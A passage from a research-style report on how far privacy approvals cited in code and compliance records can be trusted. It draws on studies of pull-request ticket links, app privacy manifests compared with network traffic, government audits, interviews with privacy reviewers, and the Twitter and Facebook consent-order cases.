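The most recent figures come from *PR4Code* (Donato, Mariani and colleagues, 2026), which covers 13,339 pull requests from popular Java and Python projects. About 27% contained a phrase such as "Fixes #12", which automatically closes a ticket when someone merges the change. Just over half linked to something outside the pull request. The researchers had filtered out pull requests with very short descriptions, which could have raised these rates, but the share with links was almost the same (55%) in an unfiltered sample of 300. In that sample,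 19% had no description.

Tracing from tickets to code also works badly. In the six projects that Rath and colleagues studied, more than 40% of bug reports and improvement requests had no commit that named them. An assessor who started from a list of approved tickets would often find no matching code, even in projects that tried to keep the links.

A reference can also contain a small typo. Rath and colleagues describe a Groovy developer who left a letter out of the project's name when typing a ticket number. A person would spot the mistake, but a program that matches ticket numbers exactly would not find the ticket. A language model would probably notice the typo too, if it looked. It should be more careful with a wrong digit, because a mistyped number such as PRIV-4812 may belong to a real approval for something else.

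Dates alone are weak evidence that code changed after a review. The same study found thousands of commits that developers had linked to already closed tickets. In one case, from a database project called Derby, the commit came about two weeks after the ticket closed. If a privacy ticket closed before the last commit that cites it, the code may have changed after the approval. But in Maven the gap was a constant five or six hours for years, which looks like a difference between two clocks. An agent that treated every late commit as unreviewed would raise many false alarms.

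Web addresses break as well. Xiao, Baltes and colleagues (2023), in *18 Million Links in Commit Messages*, found a web link in 7.3% of about 221 million commits. When they tried to open the 6.7 million distinct addresses, 70% did not work. Developers' own links go dead less often than this, because the addresses that failed most often belonged to an older system for storing code, and software tends to write those automatically. The researchers also counted any page that refused access as a failure, which is fair for an agent because it can't use a ticket it has no permission to open.

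Links can go dead quickly. Xiao and colleagues reproduce a 2016 example in which a reviewer asked what a new setting was for, and the developer pointed to the link in the commit message. By then, six days after the commit, the page was already gone.

Software can try to guess the missing links between commits and tickets. Rath and colleagues trained a program on the text of tickets and commits, their timing and the people involved. When it suggested tickets to developers, it included the right one 96% of the time, but only a third of its suggestions were correct. When it added links automatically, at least 89% were right in every project, but it found only half of the missing ones. Today's language models may do better. An agent can use such a guess to decide where to start looking for a legal approval, but identifying PRIV-4821 as the most likely ticket for some uncommented code is not evidence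 that anybody approved that code.

### Declarations that live beside the code

Some projects avoid the problem of lost tickets by putting the declaration itself in the repository. Four such formats are worth comparing, one of which is unrelated to privacy.

| Format | What it declares | Who checks it | What an automatic check can cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mozilla's data-review links | Where the review is and how sensitive the data is | A Data Steward, in the ticket | Whether the link is a valid web address |
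| Chromium's network traffic annotations | What triggers a request, what data it sends and where | Code reviewers | Whether the annotation is present and complete |
| Apple's privacy manifests | Whether the app tracks users, which data it collects, and why it uses certain system functions | Apple, when it reviews the app | Whether required entries are present |
| Signed-off-by lines | The contributor's right to submit the code | Usually nobody | Whether the line is present and matches the commit's author |

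The automatic checks all test a record's form, not whether it is true. To test whether a Chromium annotation is true, someone would have to read the code that builds the request or watch what the browser sends. No published study appears to have done this, or to have opened Mozilla's review links to count how many lead to a real approval. Researchers could do either, because both projects do most of their work in public.

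In the Linux kernel and many other projects, contributors add a Signed-off-by line to agree to a short statement called the Developer Certificate of Origin. They certify that they wrote the code, or otherwise have the right to pass it on, under the project's open-source licence. They also accept that the project will keep a public record of the contribution, including their name and email address, which is the only personal information the certificate mentions. The certificate does not cover how the software treats its users' data. The Signed-off-by line is the easiest of the four to misread, because in most offices "signed off by" followed by a name would mean approval.

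Signed-off-by lines are common enough that mistaking them for legal approval matters. Donato and colleagues found them in 529 of 4,508 Java pull requests (about 12%) and 492 of 8,831 Python ones (about 6%). Git adds the line automatically if the developer uses a particular option, so developers often add it without thinking. If a user asks an agent whether the phone-number function "has sign-off", and the agent finds such a line in the history, it should answer that somebody vouched for the origin of the code, even if the name is that of the company's chief lawyer. The Linux kernel project takes the certificate seriously enough to bar AI agents from adding the line.

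Apple's manifest is the most relevant of the four for testing accuracy, because researchers have compared it with what apps do.

### Declarations compared with what apps send

In *AVP-Inspect*, Xiong, Simhadri and colleagues (2026) tested 324 apps for Apple's Vision Pro headset. Apple gives outsiders no way to control the device by software, so the team built hardware that emulates a Bluetooth mouse and keyboard. They used it to explore each app for 20 minutes while recording the network traffic. They compared the traffic with the app's privacy policy, the privacy label that users see in the App Store, and the manifest inside the app. In a trial on 50 apps, the automatic method found 151 of the 157 mismatches that people had found by hand.

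Apple has required manifests since May 2024, according to Xiong and colleagues, but only 84 of the 324 apps had one. Some of the others may date from before the deadline. All 84 explained why they used certain system functions, but only 30 listed the types of data they collected. The researchers conclude that most developers treat the manifest as a formality.

In 41 of the 84 apps, the manifest conflicted with the app's traffic. Of the 30 apps that listed data types, 17 also sent types they had not listed. Another 23 manifests declared that the app did not track users, although it sent data to companies that the researchers classify as trackers, including the analytics firm Mixpanel.

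The tracking result may overstate the conflicts, because Apple's definition of tracking covers combining data from different companies for advertising or sharing it with data brokers, and a developer can use Mixpanel just to count visits to an app. The omitted data types are stronger evidence of conflicts. Apple also reproduced the findings after the researchers reported them, which suggests that the traffic measurements were sound and that its own review had missed the conflicts.

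Developers' replies show that identifying a mismatch depends heavily on how data is classified. The researchers found contact details for 119 of the 188 apps with a mismatch in at least one document, and ten developers answered. Two agreed to improve their disclosures. Others argued that their labels already covered the data or disputed how the researchers had classified it. The developer of a sunset-forecasting app added user IDs to its label but denied that a token for measuring advertising was a device identifier. An agent checking a manifest would face the same disputes, and reading the code more carefully would not settle all of them.

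*Enabling Multilingual Privacy Policy Audits* (2026) gives a much lower error rate for Android apps than the Vision Pro study, in which most of the apps that sent any traffic had at least one mismatch. Researchers ran apps from the Spanish version of Google's app store for five minutes each. Of 2,441 apps with a privacy label, 7.7% sent data that the label left out.

The two figures measure different things. The Android researchers looked for a fixed list of items, such as device identifiers and location, and compared only a few categories with the labels. The Vision Pro researchers counted a wide range of diagnostic and usage data and ran each app four times as long. Neither figure is a general error rate for privacy declarations, and it would be a mistake to give an agent either one as the chance that a particular declaration is wrong.

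The choice of document also matters. In the same Android study, 22.5% of 2,187 apps sent data that their privacy policy did not mention, but most of the undeclared items were the phone's model and software build number. These omissions are much less serious than using security phone numbers for advertising. Among 2,047 apps with both a label and a policy, the two disagreed in 70.8% of cases, usually because the policy declared something that the label left out. An agent would learn something from finding that a label and a policy agree, but disagreement is so common that it is hardly a reason to stop work.

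Almost half of the government apps sent data that their policy did not mention, compared with 15.1% of popular commercial apps. Nearly all the government policies were in Spanish, so an English-only audit would have missed them. Searching a multinational company's code for "privacy review" could likewise miss records written in other languages.

### Code that comes from someone else

Many of these mismatches come from software development kits (SDKs), ready-made components that developers add to apps for tasks such as analytics, payments and advertising. In the Vision Pro study, only 9.1% of the omissions from privacy policies involved data that the app's own developer collected. Four of the ten developers who replied said they had relied on what the SDK's maker told them.

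A coding agent can read every line the company wrote and find that the manifest describes those lines correctly, while a component the company installed sends data the manifest doesn't describe. Often the repository contains only the component's name and version number. The agent can report which components it could not inspect, which would be more honest than confirming the manifest.

The SDK makers' documents are not reliable either. *Assessing Privacy Compliance of Android Third-Party SDKs* (2024) compared 109 SDKs with their privacy policies and found that 40 collected data that the policy did not declare. Twenty-two collected the list of apps on the user's phone without declaring it. But 96 of the 109 declared more data than they seemed to need. Declaring too much is the safer mistake for the company, since nobody can accuse it of hiding anything, but it makes the policy less useful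 because a policy that lists every kind of data will match almost any code, including code that nobody reviewed.

Older work on app-store privacy labels found similar mismatches. *Honesty is the Best Policy* (2023) noted that Apple did not verify the labels, and described 24 apps whose privacy policies declared data collection for advertising that their labels omitted. *Disclosure Divergence* (2026) cites evidence that apps labelled as collecting no data can still contain trackers. *PrivPRISM* (2026) cites a comparison of more than 100,000 apps available for both iPhone and Android, 60% of which declared different practices on the two systems. Some of those differences may be accurate, because an app can work differently on each system.

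*SoK* (Pan, LaChance and colleagues, 2026) reviews 290 papers on privacy documents and concludes that mismatches between the documents and software are widespread. It also finds that studies of compliance concentrate on mobile apps, where the tools for analysing programs are mature. Almost all of this research is about documents that companies write for the public. An internal privacy review has a different reader and perhaps a more careful author, so its error rate could be quite different.

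### What traffic tests and code comments miss

The phone-number function would probably pass all these traffic tests, because they record only what leaves the user's device. The app would send the number to the company as declared in the label and policy, and outside researchers could not see what the company's servers then did with it.

A coding agent has one advantage over them because it can read the server code. If a declaration in the repository says that the company uses phone numbers only for security, and a function passes them to an audience matcher, the agent can see the conflict without recording any traffic. It still cannot see where the numbers came from. A label enforced at runtime would help it trace them, but most annotations are only text.

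Developers often leave comments unchanged when they edit a codebase. In the pull requests that Donato and colleagues collected, 49.2% of the Java changes and 54.6% of the Python changes touched a comment, so roughly half did not. These figures don't measure how many comments are out of date, because many changes do not affect what the nearby comments say, and some involve no program code at all. But they do show that editing a function without touching the comment above it is common, so a commit that left an outdated approval in place would not look unusual.

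## What audits, surveys and interviews show about how reviews are done

A coding agent that trusts a privacy approval cited in a comment is relying on the review process that produced it. Companies rarely show their reviews to outsiders, so most of the evidence about that process comes from government auditors, who can demand files, and from researchers who question the people involved. All this evidence is about human reviewers. Auditors can count the documents an agency has failed to complete, but they seldom judge the quality of the finished ones. Surveys of privacy teams rely on what the teams report about their own work. Interviews explain how reviews go wrong, but the samples are too small to show how often.

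### What government auditors found

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. Its broadest study of their privacy work, *Dedicated Leadership Can Improve Programs and Address Challenges* (2022), covers 24 large agencies. GAO compared the agencies' written policies with recommended practice and surveyed their privacy officials. It did not count the systems that lacked a privacy impact assessment, so its figures on assessments rely on what the officials reported about their own agencies.

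Officials at only six of the 24 agencies said they always started assessments early enough to affect a system's design, and the other 18 said they sometimes did. Thirteen agencies were not always aware of every system that needed an assessment, including one that said it never was. Thirteen could not always hold staff accountable for completing assessments. Outside experts told GAO about systems with significant effects on privacy that had run for years with an inaccurate assessment or none.

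Five agencies explained how a system can miss privacy review. The privacy office usually learns of a system through another process, such as security authorisation, so it may never hear about a system that skips that process. The agencies' examples included cloud services and existing technology that staff put to a new use. The phone-number function could easily be a case of new use. The table of security numbers and the audience matcher might both have existed for years before an engineer connected them. Connecting two old systems may not prompt anyone to open a privacy ticket.

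GAO's *Cybersecurity High-Risk Series* (2023) reports that five months after the review, the agencies and the White House budget office had not implemented 62 of GAO's 64 recommendations to them. Five months was probably too soon to expect much progress.

A more recent audit, the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Department of Justice's Information System Inventory Management* (2026), did count missing documents. Auditors checked the privacy records of 31 systems in operation at three parts of the US Justice Department. Seventeen lacked a required document: nine had no approved initial assessment, which determines whether a system needs a full one, and eight had no approved full assessment. The auditors chose the systems by judgement rather than at random, so these numbers cannot be generalised to the department's 980 systems.

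In ten of the 17 cases, staff had submitted an assessment and the department's privacy office was still reviewing it. Some reviews had gone on for months or years while the systems ran. Officials blamed staff shortages, turnover and repeated rounds of revision. In an organisation like this, an agent could find a genuine ticket with a long, careful discussion of a system in production and wrongly conclude that somebody had approved the system.

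Poor filing made the records harder to check. The department's central database contained outdated documents, duplicates and broken links, and one office had forgotten to upload a document until the auditors asked about it. Failing to find an assessment in such a database is weak evidence that it does not exist.

The auditors recommended that other offices consider a procedure from the US Marshals Service. Every month, a security officer and the system's owner go through a 17-item checklist, which includes the privacy documents, and someone signs it. But we can infer from the audit's figures that at least seven of the 17 systems with missing documents belonged to the Marshals Service. The checklists may have recorded those gaps accurately, but a recent signature on one would not show that the assessment was complete.

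In an appendix, the auditors write that nothing led them to believe the department was breaking the laws they tested, including the one that requires privacy impact assessments. That is hard to reconcile with the eight systems that were running without an approved assessment. A person or agent who found only the appendix would get the wrong impression.

Neither audit graded the completed assessments, but GAO's experts said that an assessment started late generally describes the system as it already is and has little influence on the design. Such an assessment could describe the code accurately without showing that anyone considered alternatives.

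### What privacy teams report

Companies don't have to publish how many assessments they do, so estimates come from surveys. *Privacy Governance Report 2024* (Kanthasamy, Saniuk-Heinig and Fischer, 2024), a survey by the privacy profession's association, the IAPP, has the most detailed figures. In 2023, the average organisation completed 393 privacy impact assessments, 153 data protection impact assessments under the GDPR, and 638 privacy reviews of vendors. Organisations with headquarters in Europe averaged 707 privacy impact assessments and 357 data protection impact assessments, compared with 250 and 81 in North America.

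These averages probably overstate what a typical organisation does, because a few very large companies can raise them a lot. Consumer businesses averaged about 15,000 privacy tasks of all kinds a year, including requests from people who want to see their data, while government bodies and manufacturers averaged between 500 and 700. It is also hard to judge coverage from the number of assessments without knowing how many products the organisation launched or changed. A total of 393 assessments might cover every launch at one company but only a small fraction at another.

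The IAPP's researchers calculate that if each task took two and a half hours, the average organisation would need seven people working on nothing else. That time per task is assumed, but it gives a sense of how little time a reviewer may have. In a 2026 survey by ISACA, an association of IT auditors and security professionals that sells privacy certifications, the median privacy team had five people, down from eight in 2025.

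Nine in ten respondents to the IAPP survey were at least somewhat confident in their organisation's privacy programme. But according to the *Privacy Governance Report 2024 infographic* (2024), 70% said a shortage of skills or resources had limited what their team could deliver. ISACA's survey used a stricter measure, and 46% of its respondents were very or completely confident that their privacy team could achieve compliance with new laws.

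TrustArc's *2026 Global Privacy Benchmarks Report* (2026), which covers 1,844 respondents, gives good reason to distrust such self-assessments. The share of respondents who put their organisation in the top two of five levels of privacy maturity rose from 35% to 61% in a year, while TrustArc's index of privacy competence, calculated from answers to the same survey, fell from 61% to 53%. At least one of these figures is presumably a poor measure of how well organisations protect privacy. TrustArc sells privacy software, so it has an interest in its finding that organisations with well-integrated privacy tools score higher. The finding might simply reflect better-funded privacy teams buying more tools.

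Surveys are more reliable on plain facts that respondents are likely to know. In TrustArc's survey, 94% of companies with more than $50 million in revenue had a privacy office or team. People at companies without one may have been less likely to respond, but an agent working for a large company can reasonably assume there is somebody to ask about PRIV-4821.

### What reviewers see

Two interview studies describe the reviews themselves. Horstmann, Domiks and colleagues (2024), in *Those things are written by lawyers, and programmers are reading that*, interviewed ten developers, ten privacy experts and ten team coordinators, such as product managers, who pass messages between the other two groups. They recruited the participants in late 2022 through Upwork, a website for freelancers, although most had full-time jobs. Wairimu, Iwaya and Alaqra (2026), in *The State of the Practice in Privacy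 Impact Assessments*, interviewed 26 privacy professionals from 17 countries in early 2025. They started with their own contacts and asked them to suggest others, which produced an experienced group with many consultants.

In both studies, reviewers mostly worked from descriptions of the software. Eight of the ten experts in the Upwork study received a description of the product's purpose, functions and technical requirements, and three mentioned questionnaires that the development team fills in. Professionals in the later study also described interviewing staff and drawing diagrams of where data goes. Five of the ten Upwork experts said they lacked the technical skills to check an implementation. A privacy lawyer who approved the phone-number function would therefore probably have relied on someone's description of it without reading the code.

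Many organisations begin with a short screening form to decide whether a project needs a full assessment. Two of the professionals whom Wairimu and colleagues interviewed warned that this step is easy to get wrong. Someone who does not understand the system can fill in the form incorrectly, and a broad question, such as whether the project uses personal data, makes it easy to answer "no" for convenience. An engineer who connected an existing table of phone numbers to an existing advertising tool could truthfully answer that the change collected no new data.

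The full assessment often depends on one person too. A US privacy engineer who had worked on more than 300 assessments said that a single business employee usually completes the form and only occasionally asks other teams for information. The engineer added that it is very hard to know how accurate the answers are without testing. Twelve of the 26 professionals had no explicit standard for deciding whether an assessment was good enough, and nine judged it at least partly by whether it was complete. One researcher in the study said that a good template can ensure that people enter all the required information, but not that it is correct. The automatic check on Mozilla's review links has much the same weakness.

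Product designers may make important choices before a privacy reviewer sees anything. *PrivacyMotiv* (2025) describes interviews with 16 designers and other user-experience practitioners, none of whom had conducted a privacy review. Eleven had come across privacy checks or concerns at work, usually in meetings with engineers and other departments. Their design reviews were frequent but rarely focused on privacy.

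An agent can read the code but not the description these reviewers approved. If a company gave it the completed questionnaire, it could compare the answers with the code, which many privacy experts cannot do, and report any mismatch to the privacy team.

### How a lawyer's condition reaches the code

When a reviewer approves a product on a condition, the programmer who has to implement that condition may never discuss it with the lawyer. Nineteen of the 20 experts and developers in the Upwork study said the two groups were often not in direct contact. In the most common arrangement, an outside expert wrote the requirements, a coordinator passed them on, and the expert was unavailable for questions afterward. Some companies held joint meetings or let developers comment on the requirements.

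Other studies also found distance between lawyers and developers. *Understanding the Implementation of Technical Measures* (2022) reports that contact between legal staff and engineers below management level is among the rarest interactions in privacy work, while lawyers talk to technical leaders more often. *Visualizing Privacy-Relevant Data Flows in Android Applications* (2025) draws on interviews with 16 data protection officers and legal experts, one of whom said that developers and lawyers live in "two completely different worlds". That paper proposes a tool to bridge the gap, so its researchers have some reason to emphasize it.

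Horstmann and colleagues also asked participants how they would carry out sample requirements. One was to put access control on a database table. Six coordinators and seven developers said they would first need more detail, for example who should have access and to which parts of the table. Another was to delete data after a maximum period. Most developers could describe a script for this, but a coordinator pointed out that deleted records come back when someone restores a backup. The company could therefore break the requirement even if the developer's code met it.

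The requirement closest to the phone-number example prohibited using collected data for advertising. Seven of the ten developers did not expect to receive such a requirement, because they had no control over advertising. Their response is reasonable, but it shows how a condition can get lost. A lawyer might tell the team that runs the login screen not to use phone numbers collected for security in advertising. The team would agree, since it does no advertising, and the engineers who maintain the audience matcher might never hear about the condition.

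Checking afterwards is often weak too. Eight of the ten experts relied on other employees to tell them that the team had implemented the requirements, and five said there was no process for verifying this. One said, "It's normally just sent out and then that's it." Four thought that a regular audit might catch problems later. Some coordinators and developers tested the software themselves, for example by creating dummy accounts with different levels of access. If a team saved tests like these in the repository, an agent could rerun them after its own edit and learn more about the tested condition than it could from the word "approved" in a comment.

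The professionals in the 2026 study gave a somewhat better picture. Of the 11 who explained how they check on safeguards, six followed up with the people responsible. The others had limited or no visibility into the safeguards, played no part in implementing them, or, in one case, negotiated the right to send in independent auditors. A data governance manager in Brazil said projects could go ahead before the safeguards were finished, with the company accepting the remaining risk for a limited time. An "approved" comment would stay in the code after that period ended.

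Assessments also go out of date. Six participants said organisations do not review them after completion, and one consultant said clients tend to forget about them. Others review them every year or when something significant changes, such as a new vendor. Such reviews could work well for planned business changes, but they are less likely to catch a small edit like deleting the origin lookup.

Access to privacy experts may not be enough to fix these problems. In the experiment described in *Sorry for bugging you so much* (2025), it had only a small effect on how well developers handled privacy tasks. Many tried to add a consent check before the software sent emails, but the results often weren't compliant. Participants found that the experts' requirements were legalistic and lacked clear instructions. An agent given the same requirements would have to resolve the same ambiguities.

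Neither of the two main interview studies can show how common these problems are. A result of eight out of ten experts on Upwork doesn't mean that 80% of all privacy experts would say the same, and the freelancers and part-timers in that study complained more about missing information than the full-time employees did. But the two research teams recruited participants in different ways, more than two years apart, and both found reviewers who depended on other people's descriptions and often had little way to check the result. The problem is therefore probably not limited to freelancers.

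### Is privacy compliance mostly symbolic?

Ari Waldman, a law professor, thinks these failures go beyond poor communication. In *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020), he borrows an idea from the sociologist Lauren Edelman, who studied how American employers responded to civil-rights law. The law was vague, so employers created anti-discrimination policies and complaint procedures, and courts came to treat these as evidence of compliance even when they did little to reduce discrimination. Waldman argues that the same is happening with privacy. Companies' compliance staff and outside vendors decide what vague laws mean in practice and produce assessments, policies and training records. If regulators accept this paperwork as proof, companies can satisfy the law without much change in how they use data.

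Much of the interview evidence fits the argument that reviewers with no standard for a good assessment and no way to check the software can still produce a complete file. Several of the professionals whom Wairimu and colleagues interviewed compared the lighter assessments to box-ticking. *I need to learn better searching tactics for privacy policy laws* (2025) cites another interview study, in which privacy engineers turned legal requirements into technical guidance but their organisations mainly wanted baseline compliance.

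Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan, who study law and technology, reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Privacy on the Ground* (2015), after interviewing leading corporate privacy officers in the United States and Europe. Many of these officers treated the law as a minimum and tried to protect what customers expected, and some had privacy staff inside business units, where they could influence products during design. Bamberger and Mulligan had earlier studied US plans to put radio chips in travel documents, and found that the Department of Homeland Security had assessed the privacy risks more thoroughly than the State Department. They attributed much of this to the expertise and standing of Homeland Security's privacy office.

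Their evidence shows that internal staff can make a difference, but it comes from unusually strong examples and often from the privacy officers themselves. Their 2012 study was based on interviews with one chief privacy officer and three former employees of Homeland Security, according to Wairimu and colleagues' review of earlier research. In January 2021, Biometric Update's *Is data privacy a priority for DHS* reported that the department's inspector general had later found that its privacy office had no controls to ensure staff completed the required documents. An office could plausibly improve the projects it works on closely and still lose track of many others.

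Waldman responded directly to Bamberger and Mulligan in *Designing Without Privacy* (2018), for which he interviewed engineers and others who build products. He found that the privacy officers' ambitions had barely reached them. Part of the disagreement comes from whom the researchers asked, because a chief privacy officer remembers the launches that the privacy team changed, while most engineers will have worked on many products that the team had no part in.

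More recent evidence supports a position between the two. Two of the 26 professionals in the 2026 study said they stop a project, or block a use of data, if the risks are too high, which a purely symbolic process would not allow. In GAO's survey, 20 of 24 agencies said privacy impact assessments were generally useful for influencing system design. These were privacy officials judging their own work, but many of them also admitted that the assessments often started too late. Reviews probably change products when reviewers join early and have the authority to say no, and many reviews seem to lack one or both of those conditions.

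There appears to be no published count of how often privacy reviews change the product, though that figure would do the most to settle the argument. An agent may still be able to find evidence for a single function. If the ticket for the phone-number function recorded that the reviewer asked for the origin lookup, and the change history showed an engineer adding it a week later, the agent would have good reason to think the review was more than a formality.

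## Cases that show what an approval did and did not certify

Outsiders can rarely compare an approval with what the organisation then did, but in a few cases a lawsuit, leak or public inquiry has exposed both. The cases below involve Twitter, Facebook, Uber, Volkswagen and the Australian government. None is about coding agents, but in each a careful reader could have drawn the wrong conclusion from a genuine record.

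### Twitter and self-certification

On November 10, 2022, two weeks after Elon Musk bought Twitter, a company lawyer posted a warning to engineers on the internal Slack. According to Legal Dive, the lawyer wrote that the legal department would have to make engineers "self-certify" that their own changes met the FTC's requirements and the law in general. Musk's managers expected product changes within two weeks, which was probably too little time for lawyers to review them. The lawyer was partly passing on a colleague's remark.

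Musk told employees that Twitter would follow the letter and spirit of its FTC order, and that reports of the company ignoring it were false. Gallagher and Wagner (2022), in *Twitter lawyer to employees fearing a FTC crackdown over privacy violations*, reported that Musk's lawyer, Alex Spiro, told staff they would not go to jail if the company broke the order. "It is the company's liability," Spiro wrote. His message may have reassured engineers about their own legal risk, but it did not settle who would review their work.

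Self-certification would not necessarily have violated the order, because an engineer could write the short explanation it requires for a low-risk change. But if an engineer alone certified a risky product, the record would exist but not be authentic, because nobody with the right authority would have issued it. A comment reading "privacy review complete" could refer to either kind of certification.

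The best evidence of what happened after the lawyer's prediction comes from the U.S. Department of Justice's *Opposition to X Corp.’s Motion for Protective Order* (2023), which quotes testimony from former employees about Twitter Blue, a subscription that let anyone buy the checkmark previously reserved for verified accounts. Damien Kieran, who resigned as chief privacy officer that November, testified that the team worked so fast that the security and privacy review did not follow the company's software development process. Andrew Sayler, a former director of security engineering, said some of his team's recommendations were not followed, including ways to stop people from buying a checkmark to impersonate someone else. Twitter suspended the service the day after launch because people were using it to impersonate others.

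Kieran was describing Twitter's own process, and skipping it may not have violated the 2022 FTC order. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re Motion for Protective Order and Relief from Consent Order* (2023) gives November 22, 2022 as the deadline for putting the new privacy programme in place, and Twitter Blue launched before then. An agent could easily miss this distinction. If it found a half-finished review ticket for Twitter Blue, it could reasonably report that the company had not completed its own procedure, but it would need to know the deadline before saying whether the launch violated the order.

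Other testimony relates more directly to the phone-number function. Lea Kissner, the former chief information security officer, testified that layoffs and cost-cutting had impaired Twitter's ability to build technical controls that limited contact data to the purpose it was collected for. Misuse of contact data was the reason for the 2022 order. Kissner also said that about half the controls in the security programme had no designated owner after the departures, and Kieran put the figure for privacy controls at about 37%. A comment above the function could have pointed to a genuine approval even if nobody was still responsible for checking that its conditions were met.

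These witnesses had all left the company, and the government chose the excerpts to oppose X Corp.'s attempt to end the order. The court denied the motion because the duties X Corp. wanted to escape came from the FTC's order, which the court had no power to change, and it did not decide whether the witnesses were right. Still, Kieran and Kissner were describing programmes they had run, and they testified in depositions.

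In December 2022, Musk reportedly directed staff to give an outside journalist "full access to everything at Twitter". Long-serving security employees intervened, and staff used the systems on the journalist's behalf. In a February 2024 letter to Congress, the FTC's chair, Lina Khan, wrote that Musk's instructions would have violated the order, but acknowledged that the access was more limited than public reports had suggested. Check My Ads and its allies cite the episode to dispute X Corp.'s statement that it has never come near a violation. They have a point, but this safeguard also depended on a few experienced employees being there to object, which no approval in the repository would have revealed.

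### Twitter's two assessors

The order also required an outside assessor, and the first one resigned before producing a report. Twitter had hired the accounting firm EY in July 2022. EY expected to begin work on site in January 2023, but Twitter repeatedly said it lacked the resources to help and eventually proposed March 15 as the start date, though the assessment was due in July. EY's main contact at Twitter changed six times in two months. EY also needed a letter from a manager confirming that the company had described its programme truthfully, and by February it wondered whether anyone there was in a position to sign one. EY resigned on February 27.

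X Corp. emphasises a different part of the same testimony, in which EY partner David Roque said he felt that the FTC was trying to influence the outcome before the work had started. He said FTC staff expected EY to find deficiencies and gave it a list of procedures to carry out, and he called this level of outside involvement unusual. The government replies that X Corp.'s own information had already showed controls without owners, so a report with no gaps would naturally have surprised the FTC. It adds that Roque did not say the meetings caused EY to resign.

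Both accounts could be true. The FTC had good reason to expect problems, and the staff shortages explain the resignation well enough without any pressure from the agency. But an assessor who knows what result the regulator expects is less independent, and a critical report from EY would have been easier for X Corp. to dismiss. EY never issued one, so its resignation is evidence that the programme was hard to examine, but not of what an examination would have found.

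FTI Consulting replaced EY with the FTC's approval. X Corp. reports that FTI reviewed documents, interviewed staff, and sampled and tested controls for the period from May 26, 2023 to May 25, 2025. It also reports that FTI found the company had implemented and maintained the required programme, with no material noncompliance. This is X Corp.'s strongest evidence, because an outside firm did the testing and the order barred that firm from relying primarily on management's statements.

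The findings also have limits. X Corp. published them in a petition to end the order, quoting selectively and with redactions. A finding of "no material noncompliance" does not rule out smaller gaps or weaknesses, which the order requires the assessor to identify separately. The assessment period began more than six months after Twitter Blue launched. The programme could have broken down in late 2022 and recovered by 2024, so FTI's findings do not contradict the former executives.

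The date of an approval is therefore worth checking. If the change history showed that someone added "Privacy review approved, see PRIV-4821" in November 2022, an agent that knew what was happening at Twitter then would have reason to ask for the ticket. The same comment from 2024 would deserve more confidence, although FTI's sampling would still provide little evidence about that function.

### Facebook's clean assessments

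Facebook's earlier order, from 2012, required an outside assessment of its privacy programme every two years. The accounting firm PwC did the assessments. Its 2017 assessment, which covered February 2015 to February 2017, found that Facebook's privacy controls "were operating with sufficient effectiveness", according to EPIC (2018), a privacy group that obtained a redacted copy through a freedom of information request.

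By then, the political consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had obtained the personal data of 87 million Facebook users from a developer whose personality quiz collected information about the people who took it and their friends. The government also later alleged that Facebook had used phone numbers provided for security to target advertising from November 2015. If so, about fifteen months of that conduct fell within the period covered by PwC's clean assessment.

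PwC's finding could have been accurate within its limited scope. Gray (2018), in *Understanding and Improving Privacy “Audits” under FTC Orders*, explains that these assessments were often attestations, which rely on assertions by the company. An audit, by contrast, measures a company against criteria fixed in advance. Under the 2012 order, the company chose its own standard, as IAPP's *Can FTC consent orders police privacy* points out, and the assessor certified that the company met it. MLex's *FTC-mandated privacy assessments fall short of expectations* adds that a company could change the standard from one assessment to the next, as Facebook did, and that the assessor needed only a "reasonable basis" for its conclusions. Written policies often counted as evidence.

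If one of the controls was a policy forbidding app developers to sell users' data, an assessor working to this standard could confirm that the policy existed and that developers had to accept it, without checking what any developer did with the data. The control would pass even if developers sold the data. After an earlier clean assessment, Erin Egan, then Facebook's chief privacy officer for policy, welcomed it as confirmation that "the controls set out in our privacy program are working as intended", in a statement quoted in IAPP's *Will public release of privacy audits be the wave of the future*. Her statement carefully described what the assessor had certified, but most users would probably have understood it as a broader promise.

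PwC (2018) states in the released copy of its 2017 report that only Facebook's management and the FTC should use it, and the 2015 report has the same restriction. Accountants routinely limit who may rely on their work, so the restriction doesn't suggest that PwC doubted its findings. But a developer who cited either report in a code comment as proof that a feature was safe would be using it in a way PwC had expressly ruled out.

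Facebook also relied on attestations. When it learned in 2015 that the quiz developer had passed on users' data, it asked for and received certifications from him and Cambridge Analytica that they had destroyed it. In March 2018 Facebook announced that it had received reports that they had not deleted all of it. Cambridge Analytica denied keeping the data. The certifications came from the right parties, but Facebook had no easy way to check whether they were true.

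Facebook said it had since strengthened its protections around outside apps, according to Renda's Courthouse News article on the 2017 assessment. Gray was unconvinced and called the assessments "woefully inadequate". She wanted the FTC to reject vague reporting in which the company chose what to show. According to Gizmodo, her most drastic proposal was to stop relying on corporate attestations altogether. Failing that, she wanted assessors to map how consumer data moves through a company's systems and to analyse any violations during the review period.

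The data map is the most useful of these ideas for a coding agent. A map that followed phone numbers from the login screen to the audience matcher would have exposed the problem even if every written policy was in order. An agent can draw part of that map from the code, which it can read much faster than an assessor can.

The FTC adopted some of this thinking in Facebook's later order, which bars the assessor from relying primarily on management's assertions. Protiviti, the consulting firm that did the first assessment under the order, said it had followed that rule and listed gaps and weaknesses in the programme. Protti (2021) gave the company's view in *Completing a Six-Month Independent Privacy Assessment*, saying the agreement had already improved "virtually every aspect" of its approach to privacy. The later assessor was looking harder, so the two reports do not show that Facebook's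 privacy programme got worse after 2017. A report that lists weaknesses is often better evidence of real testing than one that finds everything adequate.

Twitter's history supports Gray's argument. Its 2011 order also required outside assessments every two years, yet Twitter allegedly misused phone numbers and email addresses from 2013 to 2019. The assessments covered Twitter's information security programme, so the assessors may have had no reason to ask how the advertising team used the data.

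### Uber's approved tool for avoiding inspectors

In March 2017 the *New York Times* reported that Uber had used a tool called Greyball to avoid officials in places where its service was restricted or not yet authorised. Employees looked for signs that an account belonged to an inspector, such as repeatedly opening the app near a government office or paying with a card linked to a police credit union. Uber then tagged the account, and its user might see cars on the map that did not exist or be unable to get a ride. According to the newspaper, Uber's legal team had approved the programme that included Greyball.

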